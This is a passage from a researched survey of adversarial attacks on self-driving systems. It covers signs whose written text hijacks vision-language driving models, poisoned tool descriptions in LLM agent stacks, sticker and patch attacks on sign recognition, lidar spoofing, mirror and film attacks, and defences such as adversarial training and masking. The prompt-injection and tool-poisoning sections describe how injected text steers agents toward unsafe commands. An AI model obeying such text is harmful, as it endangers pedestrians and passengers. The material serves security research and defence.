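DERAIL's patterns look like noise to a person, but an attacker can also use written words against a vision-language model, because it can read. The model converts a picture into strings of numbers in the same format it uses for words, and its language component processes everything together. This means it processes the engineers' question, such as what the car should do next, alongside the words on a poster in the picture, and it cannot reliably tell which words it should follow.

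Chatbots have the same weakness, known as prompt injection, which lets text on a web page override the user's request. Ignoring all text would be a poor solution for a car, because it has to obey road signs and may need to follow one held by a road worker.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that make a model give a command of the attacker's choice. They wrote the task as

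max over π of Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = y*]

where π is a sign's wording and appearance, g places the sign in picture Iᵢ, and f is the model's answer to the engineers' question p. The bracket counts 1 if the answer matches the attacker's target y* and 0 if it does not. The best sign is therefore the one that works in the most pictures, which matters because the attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will see.

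First, a second language model proposes short phrases, receives the results of testing them on the target in plain colours, and proposes more, until it has a short list. The search then tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful, and draws the next batch mostly from similar combinations. It needs no gradients or weights, so the attack is black-box. But the attacker must be able to query the target model many times in advance, and the researchers assume that the attacker knows the engineers' question word for word. Those assumptions are reasonable for a robot built on a public chatbot model, but less so for a carmaker's private model.

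The driving test used DriveLM, a research agent that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then prompts it for an action. The team added the signs digitally to real street photographs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the agent output the attacker's command in 81.8% of attempts. With InternVL, a smaller open model, it did so in about 55%.

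On photographs that the search had not used, the rates were 81.9% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for InternVL. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the target command in only 2.1% of those attempts, but InternVL did so in 33.1%, so the sign affected InternVL much less than its success rate suggests. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes the GPT-4o result as "81.8% success on driverless cars", although this test used only photographs.

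The team also printed signs for a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robotic car stood in its way, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to go ahead in 87.8% of attempts with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with the sign off to the side, and 4.3% with no sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%, respectively. These rates count the models' commands for pictures from the car's camera, not collisions. In one case GPT-4o's written explanation correctly noted the obstacle and the risk of hitting it, but the model still gave the wrong command, citing the sign as a reason to think the way was safe.

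Not every sign with an order on it works as an attack. In two of the team's examples, a person held a plain sign next to a crossing with pedestrians on it, and DriveLM correctly planned to stop. One of those signs did work after the team changed its colours but kept the wording.

In a wider comparison, again with GPT-4o, phrases from the short list shown in plain colours succeeded in 66% of attempts. A random phrase from the list with optimised colours succeeded in 58%, and optimising the phrase and colours together raised the rate to 84%. Appearance mattered more in a test with a landing drone, where it raised the rate from 26% to 73%. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the team is still trying to find out why.

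Both models date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones. The rates may be too high or too low for current models.

### Patches against models that read

Burbano and colleagues also tested a patch without words on another vision-language model, in a drone-landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of attempts, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. They suggested that the model's step-by-step reasoning made it harder to fool with a pattern.

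*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three models built for driving in the CARLA simulator and found them much easier to fool. In one scene, the car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch filled an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove past a billboard at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. The attack made small random changes to the patch and kept those that brought the model's answer closer in meaning to a target sentence, such as advice to turn right. Each patch took about 6,000 queries to produce.

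With the patches in place, the three models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The team sampled a frame every half second, and on average the models gave the unsafe advice for about six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds. A tracker that makes up for a detector's brief misses would not correct an error that long.

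LeapVAD was the best model at detecting pedestrians when under attack. It still mentioned them in 48.2% of frames at the crossing, but it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. These figures total more than 100%, so in at least 16.6% of frames LeapVAD must have mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended driving on. GPT-4o did much the same with the robotic car.

These tests scored advice frame by frame and reported no crashes. They compared scenes with the patch to scenes without one, so they do not show how much of the effect an ordinary bright advertisement would have had. The random patch in the DERAIL tests was a useful control for that reason.

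The same group asked how well a patch made for one of these models works on the other two. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, reported transfer rates of 73% to 91%. These are ratios:

transfer rate = success on the other model ÷ success on the original model

At the crossing, for example, a patch made for LeapVAD succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 65.2% on Dolphins, or 91% of its success rate on LeapVAD. Patches succeeded in 58% to 74% of frames on models they were not made for. These rates are high enough that an attacker would not need to know which of the three models a car used.

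This contrasts with DERAIL's near-zero transfer between planner families. Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the vulnerability to the models' image networks, which derive from the same kind of general-purpose network, trained to match pictures with captions. If this is right, carmakers that build on the same few public models may inherit the same weak points.

But the two experiments also used different kinds of attack. DERAIL's transfer test used faint pixel changes, which are easily lost when a planner resizes the picture, whereas these patches were large and bold. The exact figures also vary between studies. The patch made for OmniDrive, the third model, succeeded at the crossing in 84.4% of frames here but in 71.8% in Fernandez and colleagues' comparison of patch attacks. That 12.6-point gap is almost as large as the average loss of 14.6 points from moving a patch to another model.

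### Corrupting the tools that a language model uses

Some research systems divide the driving among several language models, called agents. One gathers information about the scene, others recall past cases and reason about what to do, and the last plans the path. The agents call software tools, such as an object detector, to process the sensor data. They choose each tool by reading its short description in a shared library.

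*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) attacks those descriptions. An attacker who can write to the library, perhaps by compromising an outside supplier of tools, adds a malicious tool whose description includes a correctly formatted call to that tool. Language models tend to copy a format they have just read, so the agent calls the malicious tool, which returns false data, such as a report that there are no obstacles. The later agents treat the data as fact. Despite its name, the attack does not change the training data or the weights.

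In AgentDriver, one of the two systems Long and Li tested, the agent called a tool with an ordinary description 18% of the time and one with an embedded example 98% of the time. They count an attack as a success if the planned path leads to a collision or strays more than 3 metres from the human driver's. The attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases on AgentDriver and 84.2% on AgentThink, but on both systems about 16% of paths met the same criteria without an attack. Collisions were much rarer, rising from 0.25% to 4.58% of cases on AgentDriver and from 0.31% to 3.57% on AgentThink. The paths were off by about 10 metres on average, but most did not hit anything in the recorded scenes.

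Long and Li tried eight defences against malicious text on AgentDriver, and the best lowered the attack's success rate only to 78.7%. Most such defences guard against threats from outside the system, but this one comes from the system's own tool library. Someone who can add a tool to the library might also be able to change the real detector's code, in which case the tool's description would not matter. Ordinary software security, such as checking who wrote and changed each tool, would help against both attacks.

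### From research agents to production cars

None of these experiments used a production car's software, and the papers' links to commercial vehicles are weak. Bouzidi and colleagues say companies already use the kind of planner they attacked, but they cite two research papers, one on predicting how other road users will move and the other on generating synthetic training data. Burbano and colleagues say commercial autonomous vehicles allow the use of off-the-shelf models, but the page they cite describes PX4, an autopilot best known for its use in drones.

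The effect of a misleading sign also depends on the car's design. In DriveLM the language model's answer is the driving decision, but in Waymo's published design it is only a hint. To make a car with Waymo's design drive at a pedestrian, a sign would have to mislead the vision-language model. The false hint would then have to outweigh an object list that still contains the pedestrian, and the resulting path would have to pass the validation layer.

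An unnecessary stop or detour is probably easier to cause, because a safety check is unlikely to reject a path that breaks no law and hits nothing. This fits Wong and colleagues' simulations, in which stopping patches worked better than steering patches. An unnecessary stop is less dangerous than driving into a crossing, but it could still cause a crash on a fast road.

Other designs give the language model more control. *ReasonBreak* (2026) looks for weaknesses in vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and text, reason about them in words, and output the driving action. If a car relied on such a model alone, a misleading sign could directly affect the car's path, and the outcome would depend on the checks the maker had placed between the model and the steering.

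## Do these attacks work on cars that people use?

Most published attacks target models that anyone can download. Production cars cost far more to test, and their makers keep the software secret, so an attacker has to develop an attack on another model and rely on it also working on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried this on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, and nearly all of the attacks failed.

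The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States. To protect the makers, the researchers list five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without revealing which four they used. Each car has a camera that detects road signs and a display that shows them to the driver. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one, which the team calls C2, recognised both, so the team had five pairings of car and sign to attack.

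The researchers used three hiding attacks, which put stickers on a sign: RP2 (2018), from Kevin Eykholt's team, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). All three had already transferred between research models in physical tests. The attacks' inventors had not released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt patterns fooled the models they were designed for about as often as the originals had, or more often. The researchers computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The three attacks, two detectors and five pairings made 30 combinations, and the researchers drove past the sign three times for each.

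Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the rest never worked. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had fooled a production car with it, but it failed on all four cars in these tests.

Both successful attacks, one with RP2 and one with SIB, were against C2's stop-sign recognition. C2 was easier to fool than research models, on which those two attacks had published transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1%. The researchers guess that the maker tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make a real sign easier to hide, or that the car uses an older model because new designs take years to reach production.

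### The limits of a car-park test

The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres from the starting point to the sign, but at 30 mph it would take less than four. The camera in a slow car has many more chances to spot the sign, so the low speed may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The team did not test the attacks in rain or darkness.

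Each combination was run only three times. An attack that worked half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 combinations that failed might sometimes work. But all 84 of their runs failed, so it is unlikely that many of them work often.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up the sales of all five candidate brands, including the one they did not test. A brand may fit different cameras and software to different models, so the real share could be much smaller.

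The biggest limit of these tests is that no car acted on a sign. The team counted an attack as successful if the display failed to show a stop sign before the car reached it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. The driver could still see the road. In a driverless car, a missed sign could change the planned path, although a stored map might still supply the sign. Maps probably did not affect the car-park results because the team had put the signs up temporarily.

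The university's announcement sounded more alarming. UC Irvine (2025) said that attacks can make signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others, and it cited Waymo's figure of more than 150,000 rides a week. The team did not test any robotaxis, and the only attacks it tested on the production cars were attacks that hide signs.

### Cars that remember signs

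Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its position, however long that takes. The researchers call this spatial memorization. With the car parked, they displayed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there, even after a minute. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

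The car's memory of signs it has already detected makes hiding attacks harder, because the attacker has to fool the detector at every moment of the approach. It also makes appearing attacks easier, because the car has to detect the false sign only once.

Suppose that the car has 20 separate moments in which it could detect and remember a sign, and that the attack's chance of success at each moment does not depend on the others. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability

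0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Frame-by-frame results would be misleading, because a pattern that looks excellent by that measure would fail on seven of eight approaches, and one that looks nearly useless would succeed on seven of eight.

The team turned this reasoning into two measures that other researchers can compute without buying a car. They divide the approach into n distance bands and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. The estimated success rates for the whole approach are then

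hiding: Πᵢ fᵢ^(m/n)

appearing: 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where m = d/(vt) is the number of moments. Here d is the distance at which the model normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time the system needs to detect and remember a sign.

The results depend heavily on t, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows its value. The experiments showed only that one second is long enough. At 30 mph with a range of 30 metres, a t of 0.1 seconds gives about 22 moments, close to the example above. A t of one second gives about two, so the same hiding attack would succeed about 81% of the time (0.9²). The team averaged its estimates over t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

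The moments of a real approach are not independent either. At 30 mph, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second moves about 0.7 metres between them, so consecutive pictures show almost the same pattern in the same light. If the attack fails in one picture, it will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case, the attack works at every moment of an approach or at none, and the hiding attack's overall success rate is the same 90% as at a single moment. The true rate for such an attack is probably between 12% and 90%.

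The car-park results suggest that an attack's success at one moment is strongly linked to its success at others, because every combination worked either in all three runs or in none. If C2 had 20 independent chances to detect the sign on each approach, an attack would have to succeed about 99% of the time at each one to have a 50% chance of working in all three runs.

### Why an average over frames can mislead

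An attack's success rate also changes with distance. The team printed the three hiding attacks and measured their success rates outdoors against the research models they were designed for. The last row gives the estimated success rate for a whole approach.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
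| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly when the car is more than 20 metres away, but a car that remembers signs will probably detect it between 5 and 10 metres. FTE is least effective between 15 and 20 metres. A paper that reports only the average across distances would make either attack look fairly effective.

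The averages can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Frame by frame, SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often as the appearing attack from the same paper. Over a whole approach, however, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. They were 12.4% and 64.2% when the team tried the patterns on models they were not designed for. Some technical improvements also matter less than they seem to. A nested pattern raised an appearing attack's frame-by-frame success by more than 20%, but raised the whole-approach estimate only from 98.2% to 100%.

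Published success rates therefore probably overstate how often attacks can hide signs from a car with this kind of memory, and understate how often they can make it detect signs that aren't there. In the 2023 simulations, too, an ordinary tracker was enough to keep the car from running the stop sign. A success rate for each distance would be more useful than a single average, and a test on the complete system would be better still.

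Spatial memory does not fully explain why the attacks failed on production cars. None of the six patterns fooled C1, which had no such memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled was C2, which did. Many of the failures could have occurred because the attacks transfer poorly to unfamiliar models. On six research models that the patterns had not been designed for, the hiding attacks succeeded in an average of only 39.1% of frames, even before the team accounted for memory.

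### Demonstrations on production cars

Earlier tests usually involved one type of car. In 2020, technicians at the security company McAfee got a Tesla to speed up by putting a strip of electrical tape across the middle of the "3" on a speed limit sign (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). According to CybersecAsia, the attack targeted a Mobileye camera system in 2016 models, so the result is weak evidence about current Teslas.

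The tape made the camera misread a sign that it still detected. Wang and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and a car's memory of signs could make it easier or harder. The attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading of a speed limit, but close to the sign if each new reading replaces the last.

Also in 2020, Nassi and colleagues deceived driver-assistance systems with projected images of pedestrians and road signs. *Ghost Attack* (2026) calls these "phantom attacks". A projection can be very brief, and one second was enough for three of the cars in the car-park study to remember a sign. The team that invented FTE tested one unidentified car in 2022, and another team tested one Tesla model in 2024. Both teams confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

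The best-known case with a robotaxi involved a shirt with a stop sign on it, not a calculated pattern. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) records that Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo cars to stop by wearing the shirt. Some viewers thought the car had stopped because he seemed about to step into the road. He then repeated the test from the pavement and the car stopped again, although Carscoops reports that the results were less consistent at night. A fair test would also need runs with a plain shirt. Stopping is also not obviously wrong, since a road worker might hold a stop sign.

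In November 2025, Ma and colleagues published the strongest result so far on production cars. Besides filming their computer-generated signs, they tested them on cars from two leading brands on a sunny afternoon. They placed the signs straight ahead of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each set-up, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they drove away to clear the car's memory. The displays showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of runs.

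That is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, which fits the arithmetic, because an attack needs to fool the car only for a moment to make a sign appear. But the tests also used different patterns and cars, so memory may explain only part of the gap. The team again counted what appeared on a screen. One of the cars could not recognise stop signs, and all the unnecessary emergency stops the paper reports happened in simulation. A false speed limit matters more if the car slows down in response than if it only displays the limit.

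Other physical tests from 2025 and 2026 are less informative about cars on sale. *Beyond Crash* used a Donkey Car, a small model car with a hobbyist's computer and camera, which followed patches shown on a phone mounted on the back of the attacking car ahead. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a full autonomous test vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park, and a team member held a remote emergency brake. Its attacks targeted software that builds a map of the road as the car drives, and one of them used a flashlight. The University of Florida does not identify the driving software that its team's projected pattern misled.

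*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) attacked sign classifiers that researchers had trained on German and American signs. Of its five scenarios, the hardest was making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed sign, probably because the two look so different.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of crafted patterns on robotaxis. Secrecy about the software is not the main obstacle, because a car can be tested without access to its code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving this way at Mcity, a closed test track. Researchers put a dummy vehicle and a dummy child in the car's way, and it passed all ten cases. Nobody tried to fool the car in those tests, but the same method would work with a patterned sign, and it would measure what the car does instead of what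 it displays.

### The record outside research

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a road crash to an adversarial pattern. Confirming this would require a systematic search of regulators' crash reports, and even that might miss cases.

Incident databases are hard to use for this purpose because they mix experiments with accidents, so a count of entries about fooled cars would include demonstrations. The AI Incident Database includes an article about the 2017 research that put stickers on stop signs, which involved no crash. The OECD's monitor lists the T-shirt videos but notes that they caused no actual harm.

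Security companies' totals are even less relevant. Upstream Security, which sells protection for connected vehicles, counted 494 publicly reported incidents in 2025, nearly double its 2024 figure. TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) reported the count under a headline about attacks on AI, but the numbers mostly describe ordinary computer crime. Ransomware accounted for 44% of the incidents, and 68% involved data breaches. About 92% took place remotely, over the internet or another network. A printed pattern has to be near the road, so at most about 40 of the incidents could have involved one, and nothing in the article suggests that any did.

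VicOne, a rival company, counted 610 incidents, almost a quarter more, apparently for the same year. The difference shows how much such totals depend on what a company includes. Both firms also have a commercial interest in large numbers.

Engineers in industry may worry less about these attacks than academics do. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 26% of follow-up responses mentioned attacks as a safety concern, and 84% of the people who gave those responses did academic work. The paper concludes that industry is less concerned. But the 84% would match only 16 out of 19 people, and the comparison means little without knowing what share of all respondents were academics.

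The lack of known crashes is some evidence that such attacks are uncommon. If a pattern repeatedly made cars brake or run stop signs at one junction, people would probably notice, especially if the cars were robotaxis, whose operators record and review their driving. Few people would probably bother with such an attack, because there are much simpler ways to disrupt driverless cars. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who trapped Waymo cars with traffic cones. A researcher did cover a real car in a computer-generated pattern in August 2026, but did so to confuse Flock's surveillance cameras, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

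An isolated attack could easily go unrecognised. The attacker can remove the adversarial pattern before anyone investigates, and a crash after a missed stop sign looks much like an ordinary perception failure. If the car was using driver assistance, investigators may simply blame the driver for not paying attention. To identify the cause, they would need the camera's recording and access to the model, so they could rerun the scene without the pattern and check whether the model detected the sign.

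Even a complete record of past crashes would mainly show how attackers have behaved. If investigators had examined every crash in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles and found no adversarial pattern, the rate of such crashes would very likely be below one per 90 million miles, by a standard statistical rule. That figure would not show whether an attack would work if someone tried one tomorrow.

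## Do extra sensors, hardened models or safety checks stop crafted inputs?

An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to get around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Tests without adaptive attacks are therefore easier for a defence to pass. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks against ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten.

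False alarms matter too, because attacks are rare. Suppose one hour of driving in a million includes an attack, and a detector catches every attack but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 hours. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. If the car brakes hard every time, the defence could cause more crashes than it prevents.

### How false echoes fool a lidar

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is

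d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time from firing to echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts a point 30 metres away. A basic receiver cannot tell its own echo from somebody else's pulse, so a false pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds puts a point 15 metres away, where there may be nothing at all.

An attacker can make a lidar detector report a car by adding enough false points in the right arrangement. To control the arrangement, they must predict when the lidar will fire and time each false pulse to match. The first such attacks placed about 10 points, and later ones about 200. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) placed more than 6,000, enough to draw a recognisable car or person.

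False echoes can also hide a real object. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) exploits two features of lidar systems. The sensor normally keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse, and the software discards points that are very close to the sensor. A strong false echo that seems to come from right in front of the lidar therefore replaces the echo from a pedestrian, and the software discards the false one. With a vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the team removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of attempts. They also tested three models that fuse lidar with cameras, and the detection rate dropped by between 43% and 76%, even though the attack left the camera images unchanged.

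### What newer lidars changed

Cao and colleagues ran their physical tests on the Velodyne VLP-16, an older lidar that fires on a predictable schedule. Many newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a coded pattern and rejecting echoes without it. Makers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but they also make it much harder for an attacker to time an attack.

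Sato and colleagues tested nine old and new lidars. The VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could place points in a chosen pattern. The newer lidars' features also defeated removal attacks that depend on precise timing. But the team found a removal attack that needs no timing. It floods the receiver with rapid pulses, so the lidar records points at random distances and loses the real object. This worked about as well on newer sensors as the timed attack had on older ones. The new features therefore make it much harder to fake an object, but they do less to stop an attacker from hiding one.

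Even the protection against invented objects is incomplete. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks succeed more than 35% of the time on industry-grade detectors, despite timing randomisation. It also says that an attacker's pulses can sometimes match the fingerprint by coincidence. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes from earlier tests that none of these features is enough to prevent a car from missing a pedestrian.

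*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a sensor that picks new random settings for every shot. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict those settings. This is sensible because anyone can buy a lidar and study it.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories or slow vehicles. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of removal attacks on a private road at night, with a human driving at 5 km/h. The vehicle carried a first-generation lidar.

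Mirrors get around timing randomisation and fingerprinting because they reflect the lidar's own pulse along a different path. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), researchers used a mirror to attack a modern lidar on an electric wheelchair, and all three positioning programs they tested misjudged the wheelchair's location by several metres. In a study listed in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), Selma Yahia and colleagues found that mirrors can add phantom obstacles and hide real ones. They traced these errors through the software of a complete research vehicle and found that the errors led to emergency braking.

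*MirrorGuard* (2026) is a defence against mirrors, and its designers tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of it. It relies partly on brightness. In real recordings, mirror phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as the genuine background at the same distance. An attacker who knew this would look for a brighter object to reflect, so the designers roughly doubled the phantoms' brightness in their data. The brightness test still confirmed the phantom in all 18 simulated drives, as early as before. The defence caught 81.6% of the phantom data in simulation and 89.3% in real recordings. The results are encouraging, but the designers edited the brightness on a computer and nobody tried to beat the defence with an actual mirror.

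### Fooling the camera and lidar together

Sensor fusion helps most when the attacker can reach only one sensor. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that camera-only attacks had limited effect on vehicles with several kinds of sensor. A patch that hides a van from the camera does not change the van's lidar points.

Lidar can't fully replace a camera, though, because it captures no colour or texture, as *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) points out. It can confirm that a flat plate stands by the road, but not that the plate says "stop". Fusion also assumes that at least one sensor is reliable most of the time, so an attacker can try to fool both at once.

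An attacker can target the camera and lidar together with a specially shaped object, because shape affects both the picture and the laser echoes. The attacker searches for a shape that lowers the confidence of both the camera model and the lidar model. The object is difficult to make. Cao and colleagues note that objects designed to escape detection must be built extremely accurately.

An attacker can also create a matching illusion for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) combines false lidar points with an image projected onto a surface, so that the lidar and the camera both report an object at the same place. The paper relies on earlier research for each half of the attack and assumes that the projection falls on exactly the right pixels, which would be hard to achieve when the car is moving.

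The frustum attack has to fool only the lidar. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so the box around a car in its picture could fit objects at different distances within a pyramid that starts at the lens and widens with distance. (A frustum is a slice of such a pyramid.) For example, a car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres fills the same width in the picture as an object 2.7 metres wide at 30 metres. Earlier research had shown that driving systems can recognise false lidar points that conflict with the camera, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, but in this attack the attacker adds points inside the pyramid, in front of the real car or behind it, where they agree with the picture.

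Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked on six perception designs, three of which used fusion, and evaded three published defences. However, the attack requires false points shaped like a vehicle's surface. Sato and colleagues could produce chosen patterns on only one of their nine lidars, so the attack is probably a much smaller threat to newer sensors.

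In August 2026, a team from the Technical University of Munich presented the perspective-shift attack at USENIX's vehicle security conference. A transparent film over a camera or lidar bends the incoming light, so the sensor records the scene from the wrong angle. With a shift of 20 degrees, an object 10 metres straight ahead appears about 3.6 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane. On a research vehicle, shifts of this size badly affected lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's own movement. Detectors still reported objects with almost normal confidence, but in the wrong places, so checking for low confidence would not reveal the attack.

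The attacker has to touch the car to apply the film. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the camera and lidar are both accessible from outside and that owners rarely check them. If the film covered only one sensor, the two would disagree by 20 degrees, and a check that compares them should detect the mismatch. Matching films on both sensors would be harder to detect this way.

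### Which sensor errors reach the brakes

A false object in the lidar data has to get through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning before the car responds to it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and drew a graph for each attack, showing which errors lead to which others and under what conditions.

Some of their rules describe where errors stop spreading. False data affects the fused result only if it outweighs the data from the other sensors. A false object causes a prediction error only if it appears in every frame and moves. Emergency braking starts only if the system detects a danger close to the car. Other rules describe how the stack makes errors worse. If an attack works only in some frames, the tracker may fill the gaps, because it smooths over missed detections of false objects as it does for real ones.

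Zhang and colleagues apply these rules to a ghost car made of false lidar points. Creating a ghost less than 5 metres from the victim is difficult with modern sensors, so it is more practical to create one at medium range and keep it moving. The tracker then gives the ghost a speed, and the prediction model extends its path until it crosses the victim's path. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

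These graphs show what can happen, but not how often. Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements, and 15 other specialists gave feedback, but the rules are still expert judgements. The graphs also leave out end-to-end driving models, which may have no separate tracker to stop an error or spread it.

### Training a model on attacks

Engineers can also make the model itself harder to fool. Adversarial training builds the attacker's search into the training process. Mądry and colleagues, whose formula for the attacker's task is the inner part of this one, wrote it as

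min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training pictures. The outer search adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the pictures that the inner search has altered. Training repeats both steps many times, so the attacks keep up with the model as it improves.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing. If the search for each altered input uses seven gradient steps, each update needs eight gradient calculations instead of one. The training can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on small colour pictures, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%. That attack was adaptive, since it used the hardened model's own gradients, and it still succeeded more than half the time. If a car's model lost accuracy in the same way, the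 loss would affect every trip, though the car would rarely, if ever, need the protection.

The protection also covers only the changes in S. Training against faint changes to every pixel does not prepare a model for a bold sticker. Engineers can train on stickers too, but attacks that use a projected image, a misleading sentence or an oddly shaped object may still succeed. Ordinary data augmentation is not a substitute, since GTRS-Aug, a planner trained with augmented data, still collided far more often under DERAIL's pixel attack.

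### A guarantee against small patches

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. For patches, the proof can rest on masking, or covering part of the image before the model processes it. PatchCleanser, published in 2021 by a team led by Chong Xiang, does this for image classifiers.

Suppose engineers divide a picture of a stop sign into nine squares, and an attacker can place a patch with any pattern in one of them. The defence runs the classifier nine times, covering a different square each time. If the patch is in square 5, covering that square removes it, and the classifier outputs "stop sign". The other eight runs still include the patch, and in the worst case they all output "speed limit".

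A simple majority vote would give the wrong answer, so the defence checks each answer that differs from the majority. It keeps that answer's mask in place and covers each of the other squares in turn. With square 5 covered, the patch stays hidden whatever else the defence covers. All the second-round runs therefore return "stop sign", and the defence accepts that answer over the other eight.

A wrong answer cannot pass the same test. Suppose most runs return "stop sign" but the run with square 2 covered returns "speed limit". In the second round, one run covers squares 2 and 5 together, which hides the patch, so the model returns "stop sign". The defence rejects "speed limit" because the second-round answers don't all agree.

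The proof requires the model to recognise the unattacked sign with any one or two squares covered. Engineers can check this in advance with 45 runs per picture, one for each of the 9 single masks and 36 pairs. If the model passes, the defence gives the right answer for every possible pattern in any one square, even if the attacker knows the model and the whole masking procedure.

The conditions limit its use on the road. A real patch can straddle two squares, so a practical system needs larger, overlapping masks. The patch must also be no bigger than the engineers assumed. A distant sign may cover so few pixels that a mask hides all of it. In the example, the model must run at least nine times per frame instead of once, and a car has only a fraction of a second to process each frame.

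Masking also works poorly against appearing attacks, in which, for example, a poster makes a detector report a stop sign. Covering either the poster or a real stop sign removes the detection, so masking cannot be used to tell them apart.

### Training planners on their own failures

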